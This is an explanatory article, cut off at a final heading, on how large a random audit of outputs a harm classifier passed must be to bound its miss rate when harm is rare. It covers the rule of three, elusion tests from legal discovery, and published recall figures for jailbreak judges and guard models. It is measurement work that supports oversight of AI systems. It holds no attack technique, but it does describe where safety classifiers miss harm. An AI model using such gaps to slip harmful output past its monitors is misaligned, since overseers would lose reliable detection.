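# How many passed outputs must be audited to bound a harm classifier's miss rate when harm is rare

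## Why passed outputs have to be audited

A harm classifier is an automated grader that marks each output of an AI system as harmful or not harmful. Some are models trained specifically for this task, and others are general chat models given a short rubric. Companies use them on live traffic to block or log dangerous answers, and researchers use them on test results to count how often an attack on a model succeeded. In both cases, people tend to review the outputs the classifier flagged but not the ones it passed, so any harm it missed is likely to go unnoticed.

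Auditing the passed outputs is the direct way to estimate how much harm they contain. Experts read a random sample, count the harmful outputs, and use that count to calculate how large the harmful share of all passed outputs could be. But harm can be so rare that a sample of several thousand contains none, whether the classifier is excellent or poor.

### Four outcomes and the rates they define

In an invented example, a classifier processes 1,000,000 outputs and flags 2,000. Experts review every flag and confirm 900 as harmful, which leaves 1,100 false alarms. The other 998,000 outputs pass, and an unknown number of them, *x*, are also harmful.

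| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Passed | *x* | 998,000 − *x* | 998,000 |
| Total | 900 + *x* | 999,100 − *x* | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call the flagged outputs true positives (900) and false positives (1,100), and the passed ones false negatives (*x*) and true negatives (the rest). Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate, π, is the share of all outputs that are truly harmful: (900 + *x*) / 1,000,000.
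- Elusion, *e*, is the share of passed outputs that are truly harmful: *x* / 998,000. Another name for it is the false omission rate.
- The miss rate, *m*, is the share of all truly harmful outputs that the classifier passed: *x* / (900 + *x*).
- Recall is the share of all truly harmful outputs that the classifier flagged, 900 / (900 + *x*), which equals 1 − *m*. Medical writers call it sensitivity.

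Elusion and the miss rate are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, and because some papers call elusion the "false negative rate", a name that most authors use for the miss rate. The two can differ enormously. If *x* is 100, only about one passed output in ten thousand is harmful, yet the classifier passed one harmful output in ten.

| Harmful outputs among the passed (*x*) | Base rate | Elusion | Miss rate | Recall | Accuracy |
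|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.010% | 10% | 90% | 99.88% |
| 900 | 0.18% | 0.090% | 50% | 50% | 99.80% |
| 8,100 | 0.90% | 0.81% | 90% | 10% | 99.08% |

The table omits precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, because it is 900 / 2,000, or 45%, in every row. Measuring precision exactly takes only 2,000 reviews, but those reviews provide no information about *x*, so we can't use them to determine which row describes the classifier.

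Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the classifier marked correctly, is hardly more useful. Recall falls from 90% in the top row to 10% in the bottom one, but accuracy falls by less than one percentage point because nearly a million easy harmless outputs make up most of the total. A classifier that flagged nothing would make 900 + *x* errors in this example, against 1,100 + *x* for the real one, so its accuracy would be slightly higher in every row.

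One could measure recall directly by drawing a random sample from all million outputs, having experts pick out the harmful ones, and checking how many of those the classifier had flagged. The information scientist Herbert Roitblat considered the same problem for documents in a lawsuit, in a comment that appears in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012). He said that estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 400 relevant documents. At a base rate of 0.1%, experts would have to read about 400,000 outputs to find 400 harmful ones.

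### Recall on labelled test sets

The usual way to avoid a large audit is to use a test set, a collection of examples that already have trusted labels and include many harmful ones. Anyone can run a classifier on such a set and measure its recall in an afternoon. Recall varies widely between classifiers.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 model responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three human annotators had labelled each response, and the majority label was treated as correct. About 270 responses were harmful, judging by the counts of correct flags. HarmBench's dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses. Three general chat models, each prompted with a short rubric, caught 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9%.

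The last of these, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, flagged about 18 responses, of which 16 were harmful. An auditor who reviewed only its flags would have measured its precision at 89% and not seen that it had missed more than 250 harmful responses. Gao did not tune the rubric and notes that its wording may explain some of the low recall. All three chat models were also small open models, so the results don't indicate how a frontier model would do at the same job, but they do show that a classifier can have high precision and very low recall.

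*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger benchmark of 14 guard models, which are classifiers built to screen a chat system's traffic. It tested them on 79,331 samples, of which 54.7% were unsafe. Recall ranged from 84% for Alibaba's Qwen Guard down to 16% for MetaHateBERT, a hate speech detector. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard had a precision of 81% and a recall of 25%. The benchmark covers only user prompts, so it applies to grading outputs only by analogy.

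Suppose the classifier in the invented example had one of the recalls that Gao measured. With 900 confirmed catches, a recall of 97.4% would mean about 24 misses among the 998,000 passed outputs, while a recall of 5.9% would mean more than 14,000. Test-set recall would therefore be very informative if we could count on it to hold in deployment.

A classifier's recall in deployment may differ from its recall on a test set for several reasons. One is that the mix of harmful outputs may be different. Recall is an average over the kinds of harm in a collection, weighted by how common each kind is, and a classifier can catch most of one kind and miss nearly all of another. Harsh and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard caught 92% of the unsafe prompts from HarmBench, which are blatant requests for harmful material, but only 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring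 toxic text. If harm in some deployment were an even mixture of the two, Llama Guard's recall there would be 57%, which is 35 points from its recall on either test set. The rarity of harm does not itself change recall, because recall is computed only over harmful outputs.

Some of that gap may come from the labels rather than from Llama Guard. Most of the benchmark's unsafe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts and were labeled unsafe because an automated toxicity score was above 0.5, without confirmation by a human annotator. This is itself a reason for caution, because recall also depends on how broadly harm is defined. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, so that only more extreme text counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92%, though its verdicts had not changed. An operator whose experts define harm more broadly than the test set does should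 expect lower recall than the published figure.

A classifier's miss rate also depends on its setting. Qwen Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", and its recall was 84% when that verdict counted as a flag but 47% when it did not. Operators have a reason to choose settings that flag fewer outputs, because false alarms cost money. Gao's figures imply that the dedicated HarmBench classifier, which had excellent recall, wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. At that rate it would raise some 160,000 false alarms in a million mostly harmless outputs, compared with 1,100 for the classifier in the invented example. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to recognize as harmless than responses to harmful requests are, so the true number should be lower, perhaps much lower. Still, an operator who can review only 2,000 flags may have to require stronger evidence before the classifier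 flags an output, and that setting will miss more harm than the one in the published test.

Elusion also depends on how common harm is in the test set. More than half of the samples in the guard-model benchmark are unsafe, and Qwen Guard's elusion there works out to about 27%, well above its miss rate of 16%. In the invented example with 100 misses, elusion is a thousandth of the miss rate. An elusion figure from a test set is therefore nearly useless for predicting elusion in deployment, even if recall stays the same.

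### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers met this problem some years before AI developers did, and the term "elusion" comes from them. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. When a company holds millions of emails, its lawyers search them by keyword or with a trained classifier and never read most of the emails the search doesn't select. They call the unselected emails the null set, which corresponds to the passed outputs here. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the null set to estimate or bound the share of relevant documents in it.

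In the same 2012 comment, Roitblat described a strict version that he called an accept-on-zero test. The lawyers decide in advance how much elusion they can tolerate and use that figure to calculate the sample size, with a formula he said he had published in the *Sedona Conference Journal* (Roitblat 2007, *Search and Information Retrieval Science*). If reviewers then find nothing relevant in the sample, the lawyers can say with a stated confidence that elusion is below the limit.

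An elusion test in which reviewers find no harm is called a zero-finding audit. It gives an upper confidence bound on the rate of harm among passed outputs. Over repeated samples, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, or some other stated share. At the 5% level, the bound for a sample of *n* outputs is about 3/*n*, provided that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. The probability that they recognise a harmful output is the reviewer sensitivity, *s*.

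Courts have ordered elusion tests. In the best-known case, City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt, a dispute over the price of the drug Acthar, the two sides had agreed to search by keyword but not on how to check the search afterwards. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents the search did not return. The manufacturer objected to the expense but offered no evidence that the work would be a burden. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston sided with the plaintiffs in the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). He reasoned that any search misses some relevant documents and that sampling the null set is the way to learn how many.

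The order set the sample at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. That requires around 2,400 documents even for a very large null set, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018). The article supports the decision but warns that such a test has limited power when relevant documents are very rare. The standard formula that gives 2,400 assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. A two-point margin is sensible for rates around 50%, but it is 200 times as large as an elusion of 0.01%.

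Lawyers also know that a low elusion rate means little by itself. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018), a law firm's note on the Rockford order, points out that the same low rate can be reassuring in one collection and a sign of a failing search in another with few relevant documents to begin with. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that a review of the elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged as well. Roitblat's own worked case, from a search of 699,082 documents, is a good illustration. A sample from before the search had 2 relevant documents in 1,507, and a sample of the leftovers had 1 in 1,065. Elusion was therefore below 0.1%, but the drop from the first rate to the second implied a recall of only about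 28%. (With counts of two and one, as Roitblat said, the difference was not statistically significant, so the 28% is very rough.)

The practical weight of all this became clear in Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent suit in the same federal district. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones. In July 2023 the court's special master, Philip Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, had to decide whether the company could stop there. He put elusion at 0.08%, which came to roughly 530 missed documents in a null set that had by then grown to 662,502. By the standards of the field that is low. Favro gives two percent as an example of a benchmark below which parties may agree to stop searching, though he adds that they may want to go on if relevant documents were scarce from the start. (In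 the invented example, two percent elusion would mean almost 20,000 harmful outputs among the passed, against 900 caught.)

But O2COOL had meanwhile proposed another search term, which returned 28 more documents. All of them were relevant, and none had been in the sample. Favro concluded that the 0.08% figure might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of yet another search term.

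The order was reasonable, but the 28 documents are weaker evidence against the sample than he thought. Even if the sampling was done correctly, a random sample of 2,397 from about 590,000 has roughly a nine in ten chance of containing none of 28 particular documents. The estimate from the sample was already 530 missed documents, far more than 28. Two finds in 2,397 are too few to estimate the number of missed documents precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to about 2,000.

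## What a clean audit proves: the rule of three

Deal Genius's sample of 2,397 documents contained two relevant ones. If it had contained none, the estimate of missed documents would have been zero, but the sample could not have ruled out as many as 800. A null set of 662,502 documents with 800 relevant ones would still produce a clean sample more than 5% of the time. The 3/*n* bound, which statisticians call the rule of three, determines what a clean sample can rule out.

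### Deriving the bound

Suppose an auditor draws *n* outputs at random from the 998,000 that the classifier passed in the invented example, and reviewers recognise every harmful output they read. If elusion is *e*, each draw is harmless with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an audit of 3,000 outputs, this works out as follows.

| Harmful outputs among the 998,000 | Elusion | Chance that 3,000 reviews find nothing |
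|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 74% |
| 499 | 0.05% | 22% |
| 998 | 0.10% | 5.0% |
| 1,996 | 0.20% | 0.25% |

A clean audit is the likely result in the top row and would be a rare fluke in the bottom one. The upper confidence bound is the elusion at which the chance of a clean audit is exactly 5%. To find it:

1. Set (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take the *n*th root and rearrange, which gives the exact bound: *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).
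3. For the approximation, take logarithms of step 1 instead: *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.
4. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is almost equal to −*e*, so *e* is about 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*.

Both simplifications in step 4 make the bound slightly too high, so they err on the side of caution. The error is tiny at any realistic audit size.

| Clean reviews (*n*) | Exact bound | 3/*n* | Excess of 3/*n* over exact | Harmful outputs among the 998,000 at the bound |
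|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.2% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 100 |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. But Hammad, Davis and Afsar trace its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describe its origin as unknown in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024).

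Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit one of the 1983 examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. It concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make tissue visible in a scan. An established agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent had caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. The new agent's record was very weak evidence that it was safer, because the old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

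Surgeons had the same problem when they reported series of operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. The textbook formula for a confidence interval adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. With no events, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a useless interval of zero width. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical studies without adverse events commonly left the interval out.

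The exact formula is easy to get wrong. In one of two letters to the journal about *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne gave it with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, as Winkler pointed out in his reply. For 3,000 clean reviews, Browne's version would give a bound of 0.0017%, which is 58 times too low. Comparing the result with 3/*n* is a quick way to catch this error.

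### Other confidence levels and two-sided intervals

The same derivation works for error rates other than 5%. If the auditor accepts an error rate of α, the numerator is −ln α, which is 2.30 at 90% confidence, 3.00 at 95%, 3.69 at 97.5% and 4.61 at 99%. The same bound therefore requires about 54% more reviews at 99% confidence than at 95%.

The 97.5% figure matters because some results labeled "95%" use it. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a zero-finding audit the lower end is zero, and elusion can't be below zero, so the only possible error is at the upper end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for the statistics program Prism, therefore warns that the interval gives 97.5% confidence.

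With 3,000 clean reviews, the two-sided interval runs up to 0.123% and the one-sided bound is 0.100%, and both are correct. The one-sided bound fits better because the audit is meant to show that elusion isn't too high, but auditors should state which one they use. Otherwise, two auditors with identical samples could appear to disagree by more than a fifth.

### Audits that find some harm

Reviewers who find one or two harmful outputs can still calculate a bound with the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which extends the same reasoning. If they find *k* harmful outputs, the upper bound is the elusion at which the chance of finding *k* or fewer is 5%.

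When harm is rare and the sample is large, the number of finds closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of finds, μ = *n* × *e*. The chance of no finds is exp(−μ), which falls to 5% at μ = 3.00. The chance of at most one find is (1 + μ) × exp(−μ), which falls to 5% at μ = 4.74. The 95% upper bound on *e* is therefore 3.00/*n* after no finds and 4.74/*n* after one.

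| Harmful outputs found | Numerator | Estimated elusion if *n* = 3,000 | Upper bound if *n* = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0% | 0.100% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.033% | 0.158% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.067% | 0.210% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.100% | 0.258% |

The first find raises the bound by 58%, and each later one adds a little less. For Deal Genius's two finds, the one-sided bound is 6.30/2,397, or about 1,740 missed documents. (The upper limit of about 2,000 in the previous section belongs to a two-sided interval.)

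The usual bound can overstate confidence when an auditor decides on the sample size along the way. Suppose the goal is to show that elusion is below 0.1%, and the first 3,000 reviews turn up one harmful output. One find in about 4,740 reviews would also give a bound of 0.1%, so the auditor might review another 1,740 outputs and report success if they are all clean. Under this procedure, a classifier with an elusion of exactly 0.1% would pass on the first or second try about 7.6% of the time, rather than the stated 5%. An auditor who wants the option of extending the sample has to set the rule for doing so in advance and calculate the bound for that rule.

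### Small batches

These formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the passed outputs. *How many to sample*, a set of guidelines for monitoring animal welfare, uses the exact method only when this is true, for example when the sample is less than 10% of the population. In the invented example, even 30,000 reviews would cover only 3% of the passed outputs. But a classifier that screens one narrow product may pass only a few thousand outputs a month, and then clean reviews noticeably reduce the number of outputs that could still be harmful.

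Suppose the classifier passed 5,000 outputs and the operator wants to rule out five or more harmful ones among them, an elusion of 0.1%. The rule of three gives a sample size of 3,000, but 2,253 reviews are enough if they turn up no harmful outputs. Those reviews leave 2,747 outputs unread, so any particular harmful output has a 55% chance of being unread. If there were five harmful outputs, the chance that all five were unread would be about 0.55 to the fifth power, or 5%.

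Election auditors worked out convenient formulas for this because they check a limited number of precincts and want to rule out more than a few corrupted counts. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) starts by supposing that auditors put each item back after drawing it. They would then need about 3*N*/*b* draws to rule out *b* or more bad items among *N*. Repeat draws of the same item add no information, so auditors only need to review the number of distinct items those draws would include, which is about *N* × (1 − e^(−3/*b*)), or 2,256 in this case.

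*On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives a refined version: (*N* − (*b* − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/*b*)). The result is 2,253, which matches the exact calculation. How many fewer audits this formula requires than the rule of three depends on how many harmful outputs the operator wants to rule out.

| To rule out this many or more among 5,000 | Elusion | Reviews by the rule of three | Reviews needed |
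|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 7,500 | 3,882 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 3,000 | 2,253 |
| 50 | 1.00% | 300 | 290 |

In the top two rows, the rule of three gives a sample size larger than the number of outputs. Even with the correction, ruling out a single harmful output with 95% confidence requires reviewing 95% of the batch, because that output is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch.

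The correction does little for large collections. With it, experts would have to review about 29,450 outputs instead of 29,900 to rule out 100 or more harmful outputs among the 998,000 in the invented example. The correction also applies only to the batch sampled, so an operator who wants to draw conclusions about next month's outputs from this month's sample should use the ordinary rule.

### Common misreadings of the bound

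The first misreading is to treat the bound as an estimate of elusion. After an audit that finds no harmful outputs, the bound depends only on the sample size. Suppose an operator reviewed 300 passed outputs last year and 3,000 this year, and found no harmful outputs in either sample. The bound fell from 1% to 0.1%, but elusion may not have changed.

Drug safety has a well-known case of this confusion. Regulators want companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. Hammad and colleagues note that this can make a side effect that never occurred in the trials look more frequent than it is. In their example, a trial programme with 3,000 patient-years of follow-up and no liver failure gives a bound of 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If the normal rate is 1 per 100,000, the trials have only ruled out rates more than 100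 times normal.

Using the bound as a cautious estimate can also distort later calculations. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, discuss a newborn girl who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.7% chance of having the disorder. But a high false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder, so the cautious choice understated her risk. With a more realistic rate, based on expert opinion and the same 13,000 results, Winkler and colleagues put her chance at 5.3%.

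Adding bounds, unlike adding estimates, also gives an overly pessimistic total. Suppose experts check the same 3,000 outputs for five kinds of harm and find none. Each kind has a bound of 0.1%, and the five bounds add up to 0.5%. But since none of the 3,000 outputs had any of these harms, the bound on the total is also 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding pessimism among the rule's main shortcomings.

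The second misreading is that there is a 95% probability that elusion is below the bound. The 5% is the chance of a clean audit if elusion is exactly at the bound, not the chance that elusion is above the bound after a clean audit. These two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 operators each review 3,000 passed outputs. 950 of their classifiers have an elusion of 0.12%, slightly above the bound, and the other 50 have an elusion of 0.005%. About 26 of the worse classifiers and 43 of the better ones will have clean audits. Of the 69 operators who can report a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence, 38% will have a classifier whose elusion exceeds it.

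None of the 69 has made a mistake. The method guarantees that a classifier with a miss rate above the bound will have a clean audit at most 5% of the time, and here it happened 2.7% of the time. To calculate the probability that a particular classifier's miss rate is below the bound, an auditor also needs to know how common such classifiers were before the audit.

### Bayesian versions and what the prior contributes

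Bayesian statistics supplies that missing piece with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the auditor believed about elusion before the audit. The audit turns the prior into a posterior, which gives the probability that elusion is below any given value. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). After *n* clean reviews, the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

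Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every elusion from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the audit. After a clean audit of *n* outputs, there is a 95% probability that elusion is below about 3/(*n* + 1), which is almost identical to the rule of three. An auditor with a uniform prior can therefore read the bound as a 95% probability. But that prior also implies an even chance that more than half of the outputs the classifier passes are harmful, which hardly anyone who deploys a classifier believes.

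The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for assuming as little as possible. It puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does, and a clean sample removes the weight near 100%, which gives a limit of about 1.9/*n*. For 3,000 clean reviews, the limit is 0.100% with the uniform prior and 0.064% with the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors in the same symmetric family can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. The choice among such priors matters here because a sample with no finds can't show how small elusion is, whereas in most problems it hardly matters.

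They recommend using a prior that reflects real knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they assumed an average risk equal to that of the old agent, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 clean patients, the 95% limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. But most of that difference comes from the prior, which already gave a limit of 0.75% before any patient received the new agent.

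A Beta(1, *b*) prior has the same effect as *b* additional clean reviews, lowering the limit from about 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* + *b*). An operator who trusts the classifier because of good test results might choose *b* = 3,000. With 3,000 real reviews, that prior would halve the limit from 0.1% to 0.05% without anyone reviewing more outputs.

Winkler and colleagues argue that it is better to be candid about what one knows than to be conservative. That seems right for an operator's own decisions, but it is less persuasive when the audit is meant to convince someone else. The operator has an interest in a favourable prior, and a regulator may not share that prior. Reporting the 3/*n* bound next to the Bayesian limit shows readers what the sample established without the prior.

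### How much evidence a clean result carries

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) argues that the rarer harm is, the less evidence a clean result provides. It measures that evidence with a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another and doesn't require a prior. The paper comes from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. It is about red-team benchmarks, which are sets of adversarial prompts for testing a model, but the same mathematics applies to passed outputs. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

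The paper's main example is a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the chance of that result is 0.999 to the power of 520, or 59.4%. If the rate is 0.05%, the chance is 77.1%. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, as Kaur reports. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 43.5%, a small change for 520 tests. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.57% for the same result, well above both rates.

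Kaur then varies the rates while keeping one at half the other. With 520 clean trials, the ratio is 0.07 for 1% against 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The ratio is 0.97 for 0.01% against 0.005%, which is almost no evidence. Reaching a ratio of 0.1 takes 458 clean trials for 1% against 0.5%, 4,602 for 0.1% against 0.05%, and 46,049 for 0.01% against 0.005%. These figures are correct.

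More care is needed with Kaur's claim that, when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In Kaur's example of a 1% harm rate, it is 1.4 times as strong. But both results then suggest that the rate is below 1%, because a model with that rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520 trials. Kaur acknowledges this in the paper's technical part. With 520 trials, a clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the higher of the two rates being compared is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

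The main argument also depends on which hypotheses one compares. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% is difficult, but an operator who would accept any elusion below 0.1% doesn't need to. Eddings pointed out in his 2002 letter that the exact 95% bound is the rate at which a clean sample is one twentieth as likely as it would be with no harm at all. After 3,000 clean reviews, the likelihood ratio between an elusion of 0.1% and an elusion of zero is therefore about 0.05, however rare harm really is.

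Kaur's comparison, in which both rates shrink together, is still the relevant one for an operator who cares about the miss rate. When harm is rarer, elusion must be lower for the classifier to catch the same share of it.

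## From an elusion bound to a miss rate

A clean audit bounds elusion, but an operator usually wants to know the miss rate, the share of all harmful outputs that the classifier passed. To convert one into the other, the auditor also needs the total number of harmful outputs, which nobody knows exactly. Depending on how the auditor estimates that total, the same sample of passed outputs can give an upper bound on the miss rate of nearly 100% or of 10%.

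### The conversion formula

Suppose a classifier processes *N* outputs and flags a share *f* of them. It passes *N*(1 − *f*) outputs, and a share *e* of those are harmful, so it misses *e* × *N*(1 − *f*) harmful outputs. The total number of harmful outputs is π × *N*. Dividing the misses by the total cancels *N* and gives the miss rate:

*m* = *e*(1 − *f*) / π

In the invented example *f* is 0.2%, so the factor 1 − *f* is 0.998 and barely changes the result. For any classifier that flags few outputs, the miss rate is roughly elusion divided by the base rate. An elusion of 0.01% means a miss rate of 1% if one output in a hundred is harmful, 10% if one in a thousand is, and nearly 100% if one in ten thousand is. In the last case, harmful outputs are as common among the passed outputs as in the unfiltered stream, as they would be if the classifier flagged outputs at random.

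After *n* clean reviews, the rule of three limits elusion to about 3/*n*, so the miss rate is at most about 3/(*n*π). Setting this equal to a target miss rate *M* and solving for *n* gives the number of clean reviews the auditor needs:

*n* ≈ 3 / (π*M*)

The product π*M* is the share of outputs that would be both harmful and passed if the classifier's miss rate were exactly at the target. The sample must be large enough that it would then contain three such outputs on average.

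| Base rate | Target miss rate 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 60,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires a sample ten times as large. The sample of about 2,400 documents in the Rockford order could bound the miss rate at 50% only if the base rate were at least 0.25%, and at 10% only if the base rate were at least 1.25%.

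The table's figures apply only if reviewers find no harmful outputs. If they find one, the numerator rises from 3.00 to 4.74, and the 30,000 reviews become about 47,000. The sample must also be a small part of the passed outputs, which is not true in the bottom row for a collection the size of the invented example, where a million outputs at a base rate of 0.01% contain only 100 harmful ones. The small-batch correction lowers the last two entries from 300,000 and 600,000 to about 258,000 and 450,000, which is still between a quarter and a half of everything the classifier passed.

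The formula doesn't determine which column an operator should aim for. American courts have also been reluctant to choose one for lawyers. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2024 ruling in the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers. The court required the company to disclose its recall and the share of relevant documents, but declined to set a percentage for either.

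### A published base rate

Base rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are realistic for some kinds of harm. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive ChatGPT conversation in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The right-hand columns apply the formula to a classifier meant to detect such messages.

| Signs in the message | Share of messages | Clean reviews for a 50% miss rate | Clean reviews for a 10% miss rate |
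|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 12,000 | 60,000 |

OpenAI also reported that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is higher than the rate for messages. An audit that sampled users would need about 43,000 clean reviews to bound the miss rate at 10%, compared with 300,000 for messages. But each review would mean reading a week of someone's conversations, so reading time would fall by less than the number of reviews, if it fell at all.

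These figures describe what users wrote. The share of ChatGPT's answers that are harmful must be lower if the model usually handles such messages well. If it gave a harmful answer to one in ten of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the base rate of that harm would be 0.001%, and bounding the miss rate at 10% would require reviewing three million passed outputs and finding no harm.

The audit size also depends on how accurate the base-rate estimate is. If half of the 0.01% were false alarms, the true rate would be 0.005% and the audit would need 600,000 clean reviews. If the estimate left out messages that OpenAI's detection missed, the true rate would be higher and the audit would need fewer reviews than the table lists. An auditor who takes a base rate from a published source is relying on someone else's classifier, whose miss rate may be unknown.

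### What clean audits show in the invented example

An operator who has already reviewed the flags can bound the miss rate without a published base rate. With the 900 confirmed catches in the invented example, the miss rate is *x*/(900 + *x*), where *x* is the unknown number of misses. A clean audit puts an upper bound on *x*, and substituting that bound into the formula gives an upper bound on the miss rate.

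| Clean reviews | Upper bound on elusion | Most harmful outputs missed | Highest miss rate | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | about 9,900 | 92% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | about 1,000 | 53% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | about 100 | 10% | 90% |

The bound on the miss rate also holds with 95% confidence. The 900 is an exact count, so the miss rate can exceed its bound only if elusion exceeds its bound.

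After 3,000 clean reviews, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of the outputs the classifier passes are harmless. But the same audit is compatible with a classifier that misses more than half of all harm. The 99.9% is high mainly because harm is rare. If the 900 confirmed outputs were the only harmful ones in the million, 99.91% of all outputs would have been harmless even without the classifier.

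*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an ACEDS article by Lilith Bat-Leah, uses two examples from legal review to show how identical elusion tests can give different ranges for recall. (TAR is technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents to show them.) In both examples, lawyers leave 100,000 documents unread, sample 383 of them and find five relevant ones. The 95% interval for elusion is 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents. In the first example, the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, so recall is between 91% and 99%. In the second, they had found 4,000, so recall is between 57% and 91%.

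The article also works backwards from a target to a sample size. For the invented example and a target miss rate of 10%, the steps are:

1. With 900 confirmed catches and a miss rate of 10%, there can be at most 100 misses, because 100 is 10% of 1,000.
2. Dividing 100 by the 998,000 passed outputs gives a maximum elusion of 0.01002%.
3. Dividing 3 by that elusion gives about 29,940 clean reviews.

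Bat-Leah's own example aims for 75% recall with 4,000 relevant documents already found, which allows 1,333 misses, or an elusion of 1.33%. A sample of about 225 documents with no relevant ones would be enough to show that elusion is within that limit. But Bat-Leah expects elusion to be about half the maximum, and at that rate a sample of 225 would probably contain at least one relevant document. Bat-Leah therefore recommends sampling 1,078 documents and allowing up to seven relevant ones.

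### An assumed base rate or confirmed catches

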